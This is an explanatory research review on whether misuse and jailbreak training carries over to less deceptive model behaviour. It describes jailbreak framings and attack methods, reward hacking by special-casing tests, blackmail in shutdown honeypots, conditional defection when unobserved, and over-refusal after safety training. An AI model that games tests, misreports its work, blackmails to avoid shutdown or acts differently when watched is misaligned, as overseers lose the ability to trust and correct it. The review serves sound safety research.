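# Whether training AI models to resist misuse also makes them less deceptive

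## Misuse prompts, deceptive models and what transfer would mean

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Users disguise such requests, so developers also train models to refuse the disguised versions. But models also misbehave when nobody asks them to. They flatter users, cheat on the tests that score their work, and sometimes give false accounts of what they did. If training models to refuse harmful requests also reduced this other misbehaviour, that would be transfer, meaning an improvement in a kind of behaviour that the training did not target.

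A misuse prompt is a request for harmful help, whether plain or disguised. A jailbreak is a disguised or manipulative prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. For example, a chatbot may refuse to help a user build a bomb, but comply when the user asks for realistic fiction about building bombs. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreak techniques, lists it under fictional framing, in which a joke or story makes a harmful request look legitimate. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the harmful answer.

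Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to repair a function that fails its automated tests. The agent tries several general solutions, but none of them passes. It then adds a few lines that recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs, and reports that the function works. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) lists this practice, called special-casing, alongside deleting the tests as a known form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task intends. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on problems with tests that were easy to game.

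Suppose the developer trains the model until it refuses every bomb request presented as a story. The model may have learned only to distrust stories about explosives. It may have learned to recognize a harmful request however the user disguises it, which is more useful but still wouldn't help the programmer, whose request was neither disguised nor harmful. The coding agent would change only if the model had learned something broader, such as a disposition to act well under any kind of pressure.

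### How developers train a model

Training starts with pretraining. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and as it processes an enormous body of text, an algorithm adjusts those numbers to make the model slightly better at predicting the next word. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and text that other models wrote. Post-training is then meant to turn the model into an assistant whose behaviour fits a written statement of values.

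Post-training usually combines two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response gets a score called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) explain in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that the reward can come from people's preferences between answers, from another AI model acting as judge, or from an automatic check. They also point out that any such reward is a proxy for what the developers want, and that people can only approximate that aim themselves.

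According to Gui, a typical practice task in programming gives the agent a snapshot of a software project and a description of a fault, then runs a set of tests on the agent's repair. The task counts as solved if the tests pass, but passing is only a proxy, and a wrong repair can also pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward, so a false pass strengthens the behaviour that produced the wrong repair. A model can therefore learn to special-case the tests even if no developer wants it to.

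Refusal training uses the same methods. Developers add harmful requests to the fine-tuning examples, with refusals as the target, or to reinforcement learning, with a reward that favours declining. These requests have mostly come in chat conversations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness consisted of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools.

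Adversarial training applies refusal training in rounds. In each round, human testers or a program search for inputs that make the latest version of the model fail, and the developer then trains the model to behave well on those inputs. Researchers often write this as a min-max problem, in which an attacker maximises the error that the trainer minimises. Irpan and colleagues ran something close to a single round, which they offer as a simpler alternative to repeated rounds of adversarial training. They wrapped each harmful instruction in several disguises, such as a role-play or a long list of harmless requests, and sampled the model's answers to the plain and disguised versions. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refused to begin with. They then trained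 the model to respond to each disguised request as it had responded to the plain one.

### Deceptive behaviour and its distance from misuse

"Deception" suggests an intention, and nobody knows how to establish intentions in a language model, so researchers tend to define deception by its effects. *AI Deception* (2025) counts any behaviour that induces false beliefs in people and leads to outcomes that suit the system's objectives, regardless of what happens inside the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a stricter test, adapted from earlier philosophical work. An algorithm deceives someone if it causes that person to accept a false proposition as true and does not itself operate as though the proposition were true. Under this test, an algorithm can deceive without lying, through a strategic omission or an accurate but misleading statement.

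The last condition separates deception from error. An agent that writes faulty code, with no sign that anything is wrong, also leaves the programmer with a false belief, but nothing it did conflicts with its report. The special-casing agent, by contrast, wrote in the expected outputs because its general solutions had failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a smaller example. In its private reasoning about a cube-folding puzzle, the model settled on option B because B is a common answer to puzzles of that type. It then told the user that the pattern on the faces left only one option. Even if B is correct, the claim that an analysis supports it is false.

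The situations in which a model might deceive or otherwise misbehave can be very similar to misuse prompts or very different from them. The most similar are jailbreaks of a kind the model wasn't trained on. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests framed as fiction, then test it on requests framed as role-play. The framing is new, but the user still wants harmful help and the model should still refuse. Success on this test shows that the model's refusals have become more robust, but gives little information about what the model does when nobody wants anything harmful.

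Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, is further from misuse. The user makes no harmful request, but something in the message still triggers the behaviour. Reward hacking is further still, because an ordinary task can trigger it.

The most distant target is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. Refusals are poor evidence about scheming, because a model with a hidden goal could decline every request for bomb-making instructions and still pursue that goal. The attack-and-repair loop might therefore never find a failure to repair. Researchers more often study a related behaviour, agentic misalignment, in which a model working with tools chooses a harmful act itself. In the best-known staged scenario, which Kutasov and colleagues use, a model learns that engineers are about to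 shut it down and that it holds compromising information about one of them. Some models resort to blackmail. No user asked for this, but it is not necessarily scheming, because the models do not always hide what they are doing.

### Pressure from the user and pressure from training

In the bomb story, the push towards misbehaviour comes from the user's message. The programmer's message contains no such push, but internal pressure favours special-casing. Internal pressure is a reward, goal or learned habit that favours misbehaviour even though no user asks for it.

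Anthropic found a clear example while training Mythos 5.1. Some practice tasks opened on a login screen but gave no password. A model could continue and earn the reward by guessing a common one, such as "admin123", so training favoured guessing. The guessing then appeared in computer tasks that had no such flaw in training. But internal pressure doesn't have to come from a badly designed reward. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for blackmail by Claude 4: the safety training had accidentally encouraged it, another part of the training had, or the safety training had left a gap and the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AI characters behave in stories. They think the gap was largely responsible.

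This difference limits how much of misuse training can be reused in the repair step. Irpan and colleagues use the model's answer to a plain request as the training target for a disguised version of it. They note that this assumes the model already behaves well on the plain request. The special-casing agent has no plainer prompt that could supply a target, because the programmer's request was already plain and the model cheated on it.

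Sycophancy belongs partly on each side. Irpan and colleagues treat it as a close relative of jailbreaking: a user says "I like answer A" before asking a multiple-choice question, and the model picks A although it would have chosen correctly without the remark. On this view the remark is a wrapper, much like the fictional frame around the bomb, and the developer can train the model to ignore it. (It also means that this kind of sycophancy comes near to the stricter definition of deception, since the model's answer to the plain question shows that it does not operate as though A were right.)

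But a remark has this effect only on a model that has learned to please users. Eshuijs and colleagues study how a model can learn to do so. In one of their training environments, a simulated 23-year-old who wants to work in fashion asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin. The reward is the user's predicted satisfaction, and this user is looking for approval. The model's reply praises the user's insight and ends with "Go for it!" The reward makes it worthwhile to flatter users whose wording shows they want approval, but it doesn't require flattery, since a kind and personal answer that advises against smoking could also score well.

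Results on "sycophancy" therefore depend a good deal on what the researchers measured. Irpan and colleagues insert a wrong suggestion and count how often the model adopts it. Anthropic's automated audit checks for unprompted praise, agreement or contrition, where the prompt may contain no particular phrase for the model to ignore. Training against jailbreaks could plausibly make a model less likely to adopt wrong suggestions without reducing its unprompted praise.

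### What a direct test needs

A direct test of transfer would give two copies of the same model identical training on ordinary material, train only one of them on misuse prompts as well, and compare how they behave when no user asks for harm. If the additional training also included examples of honesty or good conduct with tools, nobody could tell which examples caused a difference in behavior.

For the comparison to be informative, the misuse training has to lower the attack success rate on jailbreaks outside the training set; otherwise a finding of no transfer might just reflect weak training. The untreated model also has to misbehave often enough for a reduction to show. Finally, researchers have to watch for excessive caution. Irpan and colleagues found that their most effective jailbreak training on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, also made it refuse more harmless requests that looked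 harmful. A model that declines more coding tasks will cheat on fewer of them even if it is no less deceptive, so the right measure is the rate of cheating among the tasks it attempts.

Good measures of unrequested misbehaviour exist. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent one set of tests that it can see and holds back another that combines the same features in realistic use. An agent that built a working program should pass both, so the gap between the pass rates serves as a measure of reward hacking. To test for more serious misbehaviour, researchers use honeypot evaluations such as the blackmail scenario. These are staged tests in which a model could gain something by misbehaving.

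Most published studies lack at least one part of this design. The closest is an experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train copies of one model on conversations that mostly contained a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt. For some copies, they kept the user's message unchanged but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the task never required. They then compared the copies on honeypot evaluations. The measurement is the right one and the control is careful, but the experiment isolates the effect of the added tools and instructions and doesn't compare models with and without misuse training.

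Other studies have different limitations. Irpan and colleagues trained against jailbreaks and against sycophancy in separate experiments, and scored each only on the behaviour it targeted. Eshuijs and colleagues measured harmful behaviour that training rewards, but their 11 models differ in size and family as well as in prior safety training. System cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model, come closest to covering both kinds of behaviour. Anthropic's audit, for example, scores cooperation with misuse separately from several kinds of misbehaviour that the model initiates. But developers change the pretraining data, practice tasks and rewards together between releases, so there is no comparison model that differs only in its misuse training.

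## Arguments for and against transfer

Because few studies compare models with and without misuse training, much of the disagreement about transfer relies on arguments about how training generalises. Both sides can accept that training a model to refuse disguised requests makes it refuse more of them. They disagree about what else the training changes, and the mathematics of adversarial training does not settle this.

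### What adversarial training guarantees

Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the trainer's problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

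Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $x$ for an input such as a picture, and $y$ for its correct label. $D$ is the distribution of input-label pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. An attacker changes the input by $\delta$, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes, such as all those that alter no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The loss $L$ grows as the network's answer to the altered input gets worse. For each input, the attacker picks the change in $S$ that raises the loss most. The trainer then looks for the $\theta$ that minimizes the average of these worst losses.

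If the trainer gets this average close to zero, practically no change in $S$ will make the network err. This guarantee covers only changes in $S$, so a network that withstands every tiny change to a picture's pixels may still fail when somebody rotates the picture.

For a language model, $x$ is a harmful request, $\delta$ is a disguise, $y$ is the response the developer wants, and $L$ comes from a person or an AI judge that scores the model's answer. The plus sign no longer means literal addition. Nobody can write down $S$, because a user could disguise a request with any story, role or pretext. In practice, $S$ includes only the disguises that the testers or the search program can find.

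Even when $S$ is well defined, the trainer rarely knows which input in it is worst. Mądry and colleagues searched for the worst input with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in a direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves $S$. They started from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were all similar, which they took as evidence that the search was finding nearly the worst inputs that methods of this type could find. They could not rule out isolated inputs with much higher losses. Other defences had weaker support. Locus Lab (2019), a machine-learning group at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that testing with a weak attack can give a false impression of robustness, and noted that stronger attacks had defeated the vast majority of heuristic defences.

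The loss imposes a separate limit. If the search reached every possible disguise for a bomb request and the model refused them all, the loss would be zero, but the coding agent could still special-case its tests because the judge scores only harmful help. Adding honesty about code to the loss would help only with cheats that the judge could recognise. Any benefit that misuse training brings to the coding agent therefore has to come from the model generalising beyond both $S$ and $L$.

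### The shared-trait argument

The case for transfer depends on the view that training on a narrow set of examples changes broad traits, such as honesty or concern for other people, as well as particular responses. Refusing a manipulative user exercises some of these traits, which also affect what the model does when no user wants anything harmful. On this view, a model trained to refuse manipulators should also cheat and deceive less.

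The best evidence that narrow training can change broad traits comes from training that made models worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance, then asked it 44 questions that might draw out malicious or illegal suggestions. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct answers in the same domains had no such effect, so fine-tuning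 alone was not responsible. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, they suggest that training was drawing on something already present in the model.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each of which may correspond to a recognisable concept. Of 2.1 million features, it identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Amplifying the most effective one, called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Some of the misaligned reasoning models also mentioned a different character in their private reasoning, such as "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now",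 the name of a well-known jailbreak.

The shared-trait argument depends on some connection between giving in to jailbreaks and deceiving people. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar connection in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Amplifying single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models. If the same internal structure supports both jailbroken and deceptive behaviour, training that weakens it to stop jailbreaks might also reduce deception.

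Some evidence suggests that such a structure exists before any bad training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified a small part of one model's internal activity and removed it throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. Injecting the structure into a copy without the bad training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be the only reason broad misalignment fell. If so, the result is little evidence about how a narrow behaviour spreads once learned. Both papers changed the features through harmful fine-tuning or direct intervention, so neither shows that training a model to resist jailbreaks would weaken them.

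### From bad traits to good ones

Emergent misalignment supports transfer only if the effects of good training spread in much the same way as those of bad training. One result from Wang and colleagues seems to show this. After fine-tuning on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, further fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Harmless data could do this even when it was unrelated to alignment.

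However, GPT-4o had behaved well before the researchers damaged it. A few hundred ordinary examples may be enough to restore a model's earlier state but not to give it a trait it never had. If the coding agent learned to cheat during the same reinforcement learning that made it good at programming, it has no such earlier state to restore.

Good examples may also shape a model's character less than bad ones do. An honest, competent assistant would be unlikely to hand over insecure code without a warning, so training a model to do this favours a different sort of character. A refusal to help build a bomb is much less informative about character. An honest assistant would refuse, but so would a model that follows a list of forbidden topics or one that has merely learned what its graders reward. Refusal training rewards all three equally. Examples that only an honest model would produce should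 do more to encourage honesty, which is one reason to reinforce it directly.

A comparison by Wang and colleagues comes closer to testing misuse training itself. They repeated their experiments on "helpful-only" models, which were trained without the usual safety data. If safety training had made the ordinary models' character more robust, they should have become less misaligned than the helpful-only models. After supervised fine-tuning, both versions of GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree. After reinforcement learning, however, the helpful-only version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. The researchers hypothesize that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own responses, as it does in reinforcement learning. The o3-mini result is modest evidence for transfer in the setting where reward hacking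 usually develops. But the comparison concerns ordinary safety training rather than resistance to jailbreaks in particular, and the helpful-only o3-mini was not free of safety behaviour, since it still refused requests in some domains.

Even harmful training does not affect all of a model's answers equally. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied 12 combinations of open model and harmful dataset. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how much the model's internal activity on each of 822 chat prompts differed from its activity on the training examples. Afterwards, they scored how evil the fine-tuned model's answer to each prompt was. The greater the difference in activity, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering). They report averages for groups of up to 20 prompts,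 so individual prompts may follow the pattern less closely. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted the variation.

The format of the examples made a large difference. When Li and colleagues kept a dataset's content but rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Similarly, Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs derived from the same material did.

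If the effects of good training spread in the same way, training a model to refuse in chat should mostly improve its behaviour in chat. A coding agent's work, such as editing files and reading test results, differs greatly from a conversation about explosives in both subject and format. Developers could reduce the difference by placing misuse prompts in settings where the model uses tools.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil persona. Soligo and colleagues had proposed in 2025 that models trained on different harmful data converge on a single internal "misalignment direction". Li and colleagues extracted such a direction from a model trained on insecure code, but removing it from a copy trained on bad medical advice made that copy more misaligned. This is a serious problem for any version of the shared-trait argument that relies on one general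 dimension from bad to good. It is less of a problem for the weaker claim that several related traits overlap, and the features that Wang and colleagues found worked across multiple misaligned models.

Emergent misalignment may also be partly damage to the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can degrade a model's ability to portray a wide range of distinct characters, as well as changing its usual character for the worse. Insofar as this is right, the damage has no counterpart in good training, because an undamaged model has nothing to repair.

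### Why refusals may not spread

Critics of transfer can point out that refusals often fail to carry over even between two versions of the same request. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call one cause mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model learns to understand and act on requests in forms it was not trained to refuse, such as an unusual encoding.

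Wei and colleagues also describe competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two aims against the third. Using both ideas, they designed attacks that succeeded on all 32 harmful requests in a set drawn from the developers' own testing of GPT-4 and Claude. Those models are now very old, so the success rate is a poor guide to current ones. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the explanation, and reports that combinations of attacks can get past safety training that blocks each attack separately. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons for many failures are still poorly understood.

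Better misuse training could partly answer the objection from mismatched generalization. If a model learns to refuse harmful requests in forms it has never seen, its refusals cover as much as its understanding does, at least for that sort of request. But those refusals would be no more relevant to the case of the programmer's failing function than before.

Competing objectives are harder to deal with. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not resolve the conflict, because it comes from what the training rewards. The coding agent has a different conflict, between passing the tests and reporting honestly that it could not. Refusal training penalises helpfulness on harmful requests but does not change the reward for passing tests, so the incentive that led the agent to special-case them is as strong as before.

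The model may instead have learned only a rule for recognising harmful requests, and no relevant trait. A rule and a trait can produce the same refusals on every training prompt, so a falling attack success rate does not show which one the model learned. Irpan and colleagues saw more refusals of harmless requests after jailbreak training, as would be expected from a rule that depends on how a request looks, but an overcautious trait would also produce them.

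### Misbehaviour removed or hidden

If testers catch a model lying about its work, train it on those cases, and never see it lie again, the training may have removed whatever led to the lies, or the model may now lie only under conditions the testers don't create. The training loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the model's outputs for the inputs the testers tried.

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, describes three ways a model can still fail after adversarial training. Users may encounter situations the testers never considered, attackers may search harder than the testers did, and an intelligent system may deliberately behave well when it suspects it is in training. More searching by testers helps with the first two problems but may do little about the third, because the model may be responding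 to the search itself.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) calls this last problem conditional defection. The condition could be as simple as the date, since a model that has read a lot of web text may be able to estimate when its training ended.

A worked example shows how much a clean test record can establish. Suppose there is a 10% prior probability that a model misbehaves whenever a certain rare cue appears, and a 90% probability that it never misbehaves. Testers then observe $n$ = 100,000 training prompts without any misbehaviour. If the cue appears in a fraction $q$ of prompts, the chance that none of the 100,000 contains it is $(1-q)^n$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is the kind that misbehaves becomes

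$$\frac{0.1\,(1-q)^{n}}{0.1\,(1-q)^{n}+0.9}$$

| How often the cue appears | Chance that 100,000 prompts all lack it | Remaining probability of the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 prompts | 0.0045% | 0.0005% |
| Once in 100,000 prompts | 36.8% | 3.9% |
| Once in a million prompts | 90.5% | 9.1% |
| Never during training | 100% | 10% |

The clean record practically rules out the bad model if the cue appears once in ten thousand prompts. If the cue appears once in a million, the record lowers the probability of the bad model only from 10% to about 9.1%, and getting it below 1% would take roughly 2.4 million clean prompts. Yet a service that handled ten million prompts a day would receive that cue about ten times daily.

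The 10% starting point is arbitrary. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and equally likely to contain the cue, and that the bad model misbehaves every time it meets the cue and at no other time. It also assumes that the testers always notice the misbehavior and that the model does not change while they watch. Some of these assumptions are generous. If the cue is a sign that nobody is checking, it may never appear in training, and then the last row applies however many prompts the testers collect. But a targeted search could make the cue far more common in testing than in ordinary use, which is the main argument for adversarial training over ordinary sampling.

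Hubinger does a related calculation for a model that fails at random, with no cue. He assumes that the failure rate is the same in training and deployment, and his prior treats every possible rate as equally likely. After $n$ steps of training without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in $m$ steps of deployment is $m/(m+n+1)$. That is about one half if deployment lasts as long as training, and about 91% if it lasts ten times as long. Hubinger calls his prior conservative, and a developer with good reason to think failures are rare could use a more optimistic one. The result is still a reason not to rely on a clean record when a single failure would be catastrophic.

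The most serious situations are also the hardest to test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which a system could actually succeed in going rogue. A developer cannot safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to go rogue, and a simulated opportunity may contain signs that it is not real.

None of this shows that hiding is more likely than removal. A model that hides has to keep judging whether it is in a test, while a model that behaves well can earn the same reward without that work. Training might therefore favour the simpler model. ARC adds that even a very careful deceptive model would probably make a mistake occasionally, and so have a higher rate of catastrophic behaviour than a benign one. The rate could still be far too low for testers to notice. Researchers have planted backdoors in models to find out whether training removes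 or hides them, but a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to remove than one a model develops by itself.

### Proposals for inputs nobody can generate

In 2019 Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger considered whether adversarial training could deal with a failure that no tester can trigger. Their standard was "acceptable" behaviour, which is less demanding than good performance. Making an honest mistake or failing to do anything interesting is acceptable, but deceiving the overseers might not be. Christiano thought a model could always meet such a standard without its task becoming much harder.

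Hubinger explains why it isn't enough to add acceptability to the ordinary training loss. Doing so controls average behaviour on inputs like those in training, and the guarantee no longer holds when deployment inputs differ. Christiano's example shows that training the model against an adversary that searches for unacceptable behaviour can also fail. In the example, a model behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but the adversary cannot produce the pair, even if it understands exactly what triggers the misbehaviour. If someone later publishes the factors, the model will misbehave in deployment after passing every test.

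Christiano replied by relaxing the adversary's job, which is why Hubinger calls the approach relaxed adversarial training. The adversary only has to describe a situation, called a pseudo-input, rather than produce the bad input itself. One example is "the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048". The trainer then penalises the model if it would behave unacceptably in that situation. The allowed descriptions need limits, since any model would fail on "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone".

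Hubinger replaced this limit with a weighting by probability. For a pseudo-input $\alpha$, he approximates the risk in deployment as

$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\; P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha)$$

The adversary looks for the description that makes this product largest. Far-fetched situations give a small product because $P(\alpha)$ is tiny. For the bad model in the worked example, the description "the prompt contains the cue" has a probability of one in a million, and misbehaviour is certain once the cue appears, so the product is one in a million. The approximation can understate the risk for a model with several unrelated cues because it counts only the worst one.

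This approach would loosen both limits on ordinary adversarial training. Trainers could use descriptions of inputs to search among inputs that nobody can write down. If the standard of acceptable behavior included honesty, the loss would cover dishonesty as well as responses to harmful requests. Transfer would also matter less, because trainers would be working on deception directly.

The overseer then has the difficult task of estimating how the model would behave on an input that doesn't exist. Hubinger proposes building the overseer from the model itself, with humans and extra computation to make it more capable. A deceptive model could corrupt its own oversight, so the checks would have to catch problems before the model can fool them. The overseer should also treat a model as risky until there is evidence that it is safe. Hubinger thinks the hardest requirement to meet is that there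 be a competitive model whose good behaviour the overseer can verify. He concludes that the proposal is unlikely to work without much better transparency, meaning methods for working out from a model's internals what it knows, what it is aiming for and which conditions its decisions depend on.

ARC has been trying to do part of this mathematically, by estimating the probability of a catastrophic output from the network's structure without having to find an input that causes one. For example, suppose a catastrophe happens only if 20 independent features are active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. The estimated probability is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is too low to confirm by sampling. When ARC published the proposal, its methods had not yet beaten baselines that used importance sampling, a standard technique that draws suspicious cases more often and corrects for the oversampling.

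A more recent research agenda from ARC reports algorithms that estimate the average output of simple networks more efficiently than random sampling. For such estimates, it forbids inferring that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. But ARC still lacks a general way to identify the structure that training creates and has done little concrete work on realistic inputs, such as the messages people send to chatbots. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good score for the wrong reasons, which would address reward hacking as well as deception, but the agenda acknowledges that it cannot explain how this would work.

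## Experiments on unfamiliar jailbreaks and on sycophancy

The smallest generalization to test is whether a model trained to resist some jailbreaks also resists unfamiliar ones. Researchers have made a lot of progress on this. They have done much less to test whether training against jailbreaks also makes a model less sycophantic, and the most direct experiment had a puzzling result.

### From known jailbreaks to new ones

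Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for language models because text can't be changed gradually. In an image, a program can brighten a pixel slightly and measure whether the loss rises, but a prompt consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a program can only swap one token for another. R2D2, the first version of adversarial training to protect language models against a variety of attacks, searched for strings of tokens that made a harmful answer more likely when added after a request. Finding one such string took more than 2,500 runs of the model.

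*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) described a method that needs much less computation. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be changed by any amount. The method alters the embeddings of a harmful request in ten small steps, each in a direction that makes a harmful answer more likely. It then trains the model to reply "Sorry, I can't do that" to the altered request and lowers the probability of the harmful answer. (Latent adversarial training, a related method, alters the activity of the network's hidden layers instead.) Users cannot type the altered requests, because the new embeddings generally match no real token. The experiment tested whether resistance to these requests would carry over to jailbreaks written in words.

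Training with altered embeddings did, to a large extent, protect models against unfamiliar jailbreaks. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, the success rate of the token search fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, and that of AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, fell from 65% to zero. But PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary English, still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 90%. A variant that trains the model to prefer the safe answer over the harmful one cut PAIR's success rate to 7.5%. When the researchers tested this variant without the altered embeddings on another model, robustness did not improve, so fine-tuning alone was not responsible. They tested only 40 harmful requests, and all the models are now very old.

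Some of this robustness came from refusing too much. The researchers wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. Phi-3-Mini, another small model, answered 97.5% of them before training and 65% afterwards, though the preference variant still answered 90%. A model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5%. It refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb", but answered both when they began with "Could you please". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed similar behaviour in their own models and attributed it to training data that consists largely of commands. These models had partly learned to refuse commands, which a test set made up only of commands would not have revealed.

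An obvious remedy is more varied training data. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of old techniques, or "skills". They extracted skills from 32 papers on attacks published over two years and compressed them into a dictionary of basic ones. They could then describe an unseen attack as a combination of a few entries, and the descriptions got better as the dictionary covered more skills. Training models on many combinations of skills, rather than on separate attacks, substantially improved their resistance to unseen jailbreaks, including those spread over several messages, while keeping needless refusals low. Adding more examples was not enough without covering more skills.

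If the hypothesis is right, developers have a practical way to prepare for jailbreaks that nobody has written yet. But success on unfamiliar jailbreaks would then be weaker evidence of a broad change in the model, because the model may already have been trained on all their parts.

### Training a model to ignore the wrapper

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind use what they call consistency training against both jailbreaks and sycophancy. It starts from pairs of prompts, in which the clean prompt is the plain request and the wrapped prompt adds a jailbreak or a user's opinion.

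They compare two ways to make the model treat the wrapped prompt like the clean one. Output matching (bias-augmented consistency training) uses the model's own answer to the clean prompt as the training target for the wrapped one. Nobody has to write the targets by hand, and if the developer changes the rules on what to refuse, the targets change too.

Activation matching works on the network's internal activity while it reads the prompt. The researchers first checked that this activity mattered. They recorded the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a clean question and copied it into the network as it read the wrapped version. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activity at a single layer achieved only 65%. They then trained networks to produce the clean activity by themselves, using the loss

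$$\ell(p_{\text{wrapped}}, p_{\text{clean}}) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\,\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_{0},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right\rVert^{2}\,\right]$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers describing the network's activity at layer $l$ on token $t$, and $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ are the network's current parameters and its parameters before training. The double bars denote the distance between the two lists, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the squared distance over layers and tokens. The clean activity is a fixed target, so training can reduce the loss only by changing how the network processes the wrapped prompt.

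For example, suppose a user says she likes answer A and then asks what 2 + 2 is, with 5 as option A and 4 as option B. The question and options appear in both the wrapped and unwrapped prompts, so the loss compares the activity on those tokens. In the wrapped prompt, that activity also reflects the user's remark, and training reduces the remark's influence. Comparing every token made training unstable, so the researchers used only the final stretch of text that the two prompts share. Jailbreaks that add text at the end leave little to compare, but the method still helped somewhat against them.

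The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first four rows are for copies trained on jailbreaks, and the last two are for separate copies trained on sycophancy.

| Measure | Before training | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Attack success rate, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
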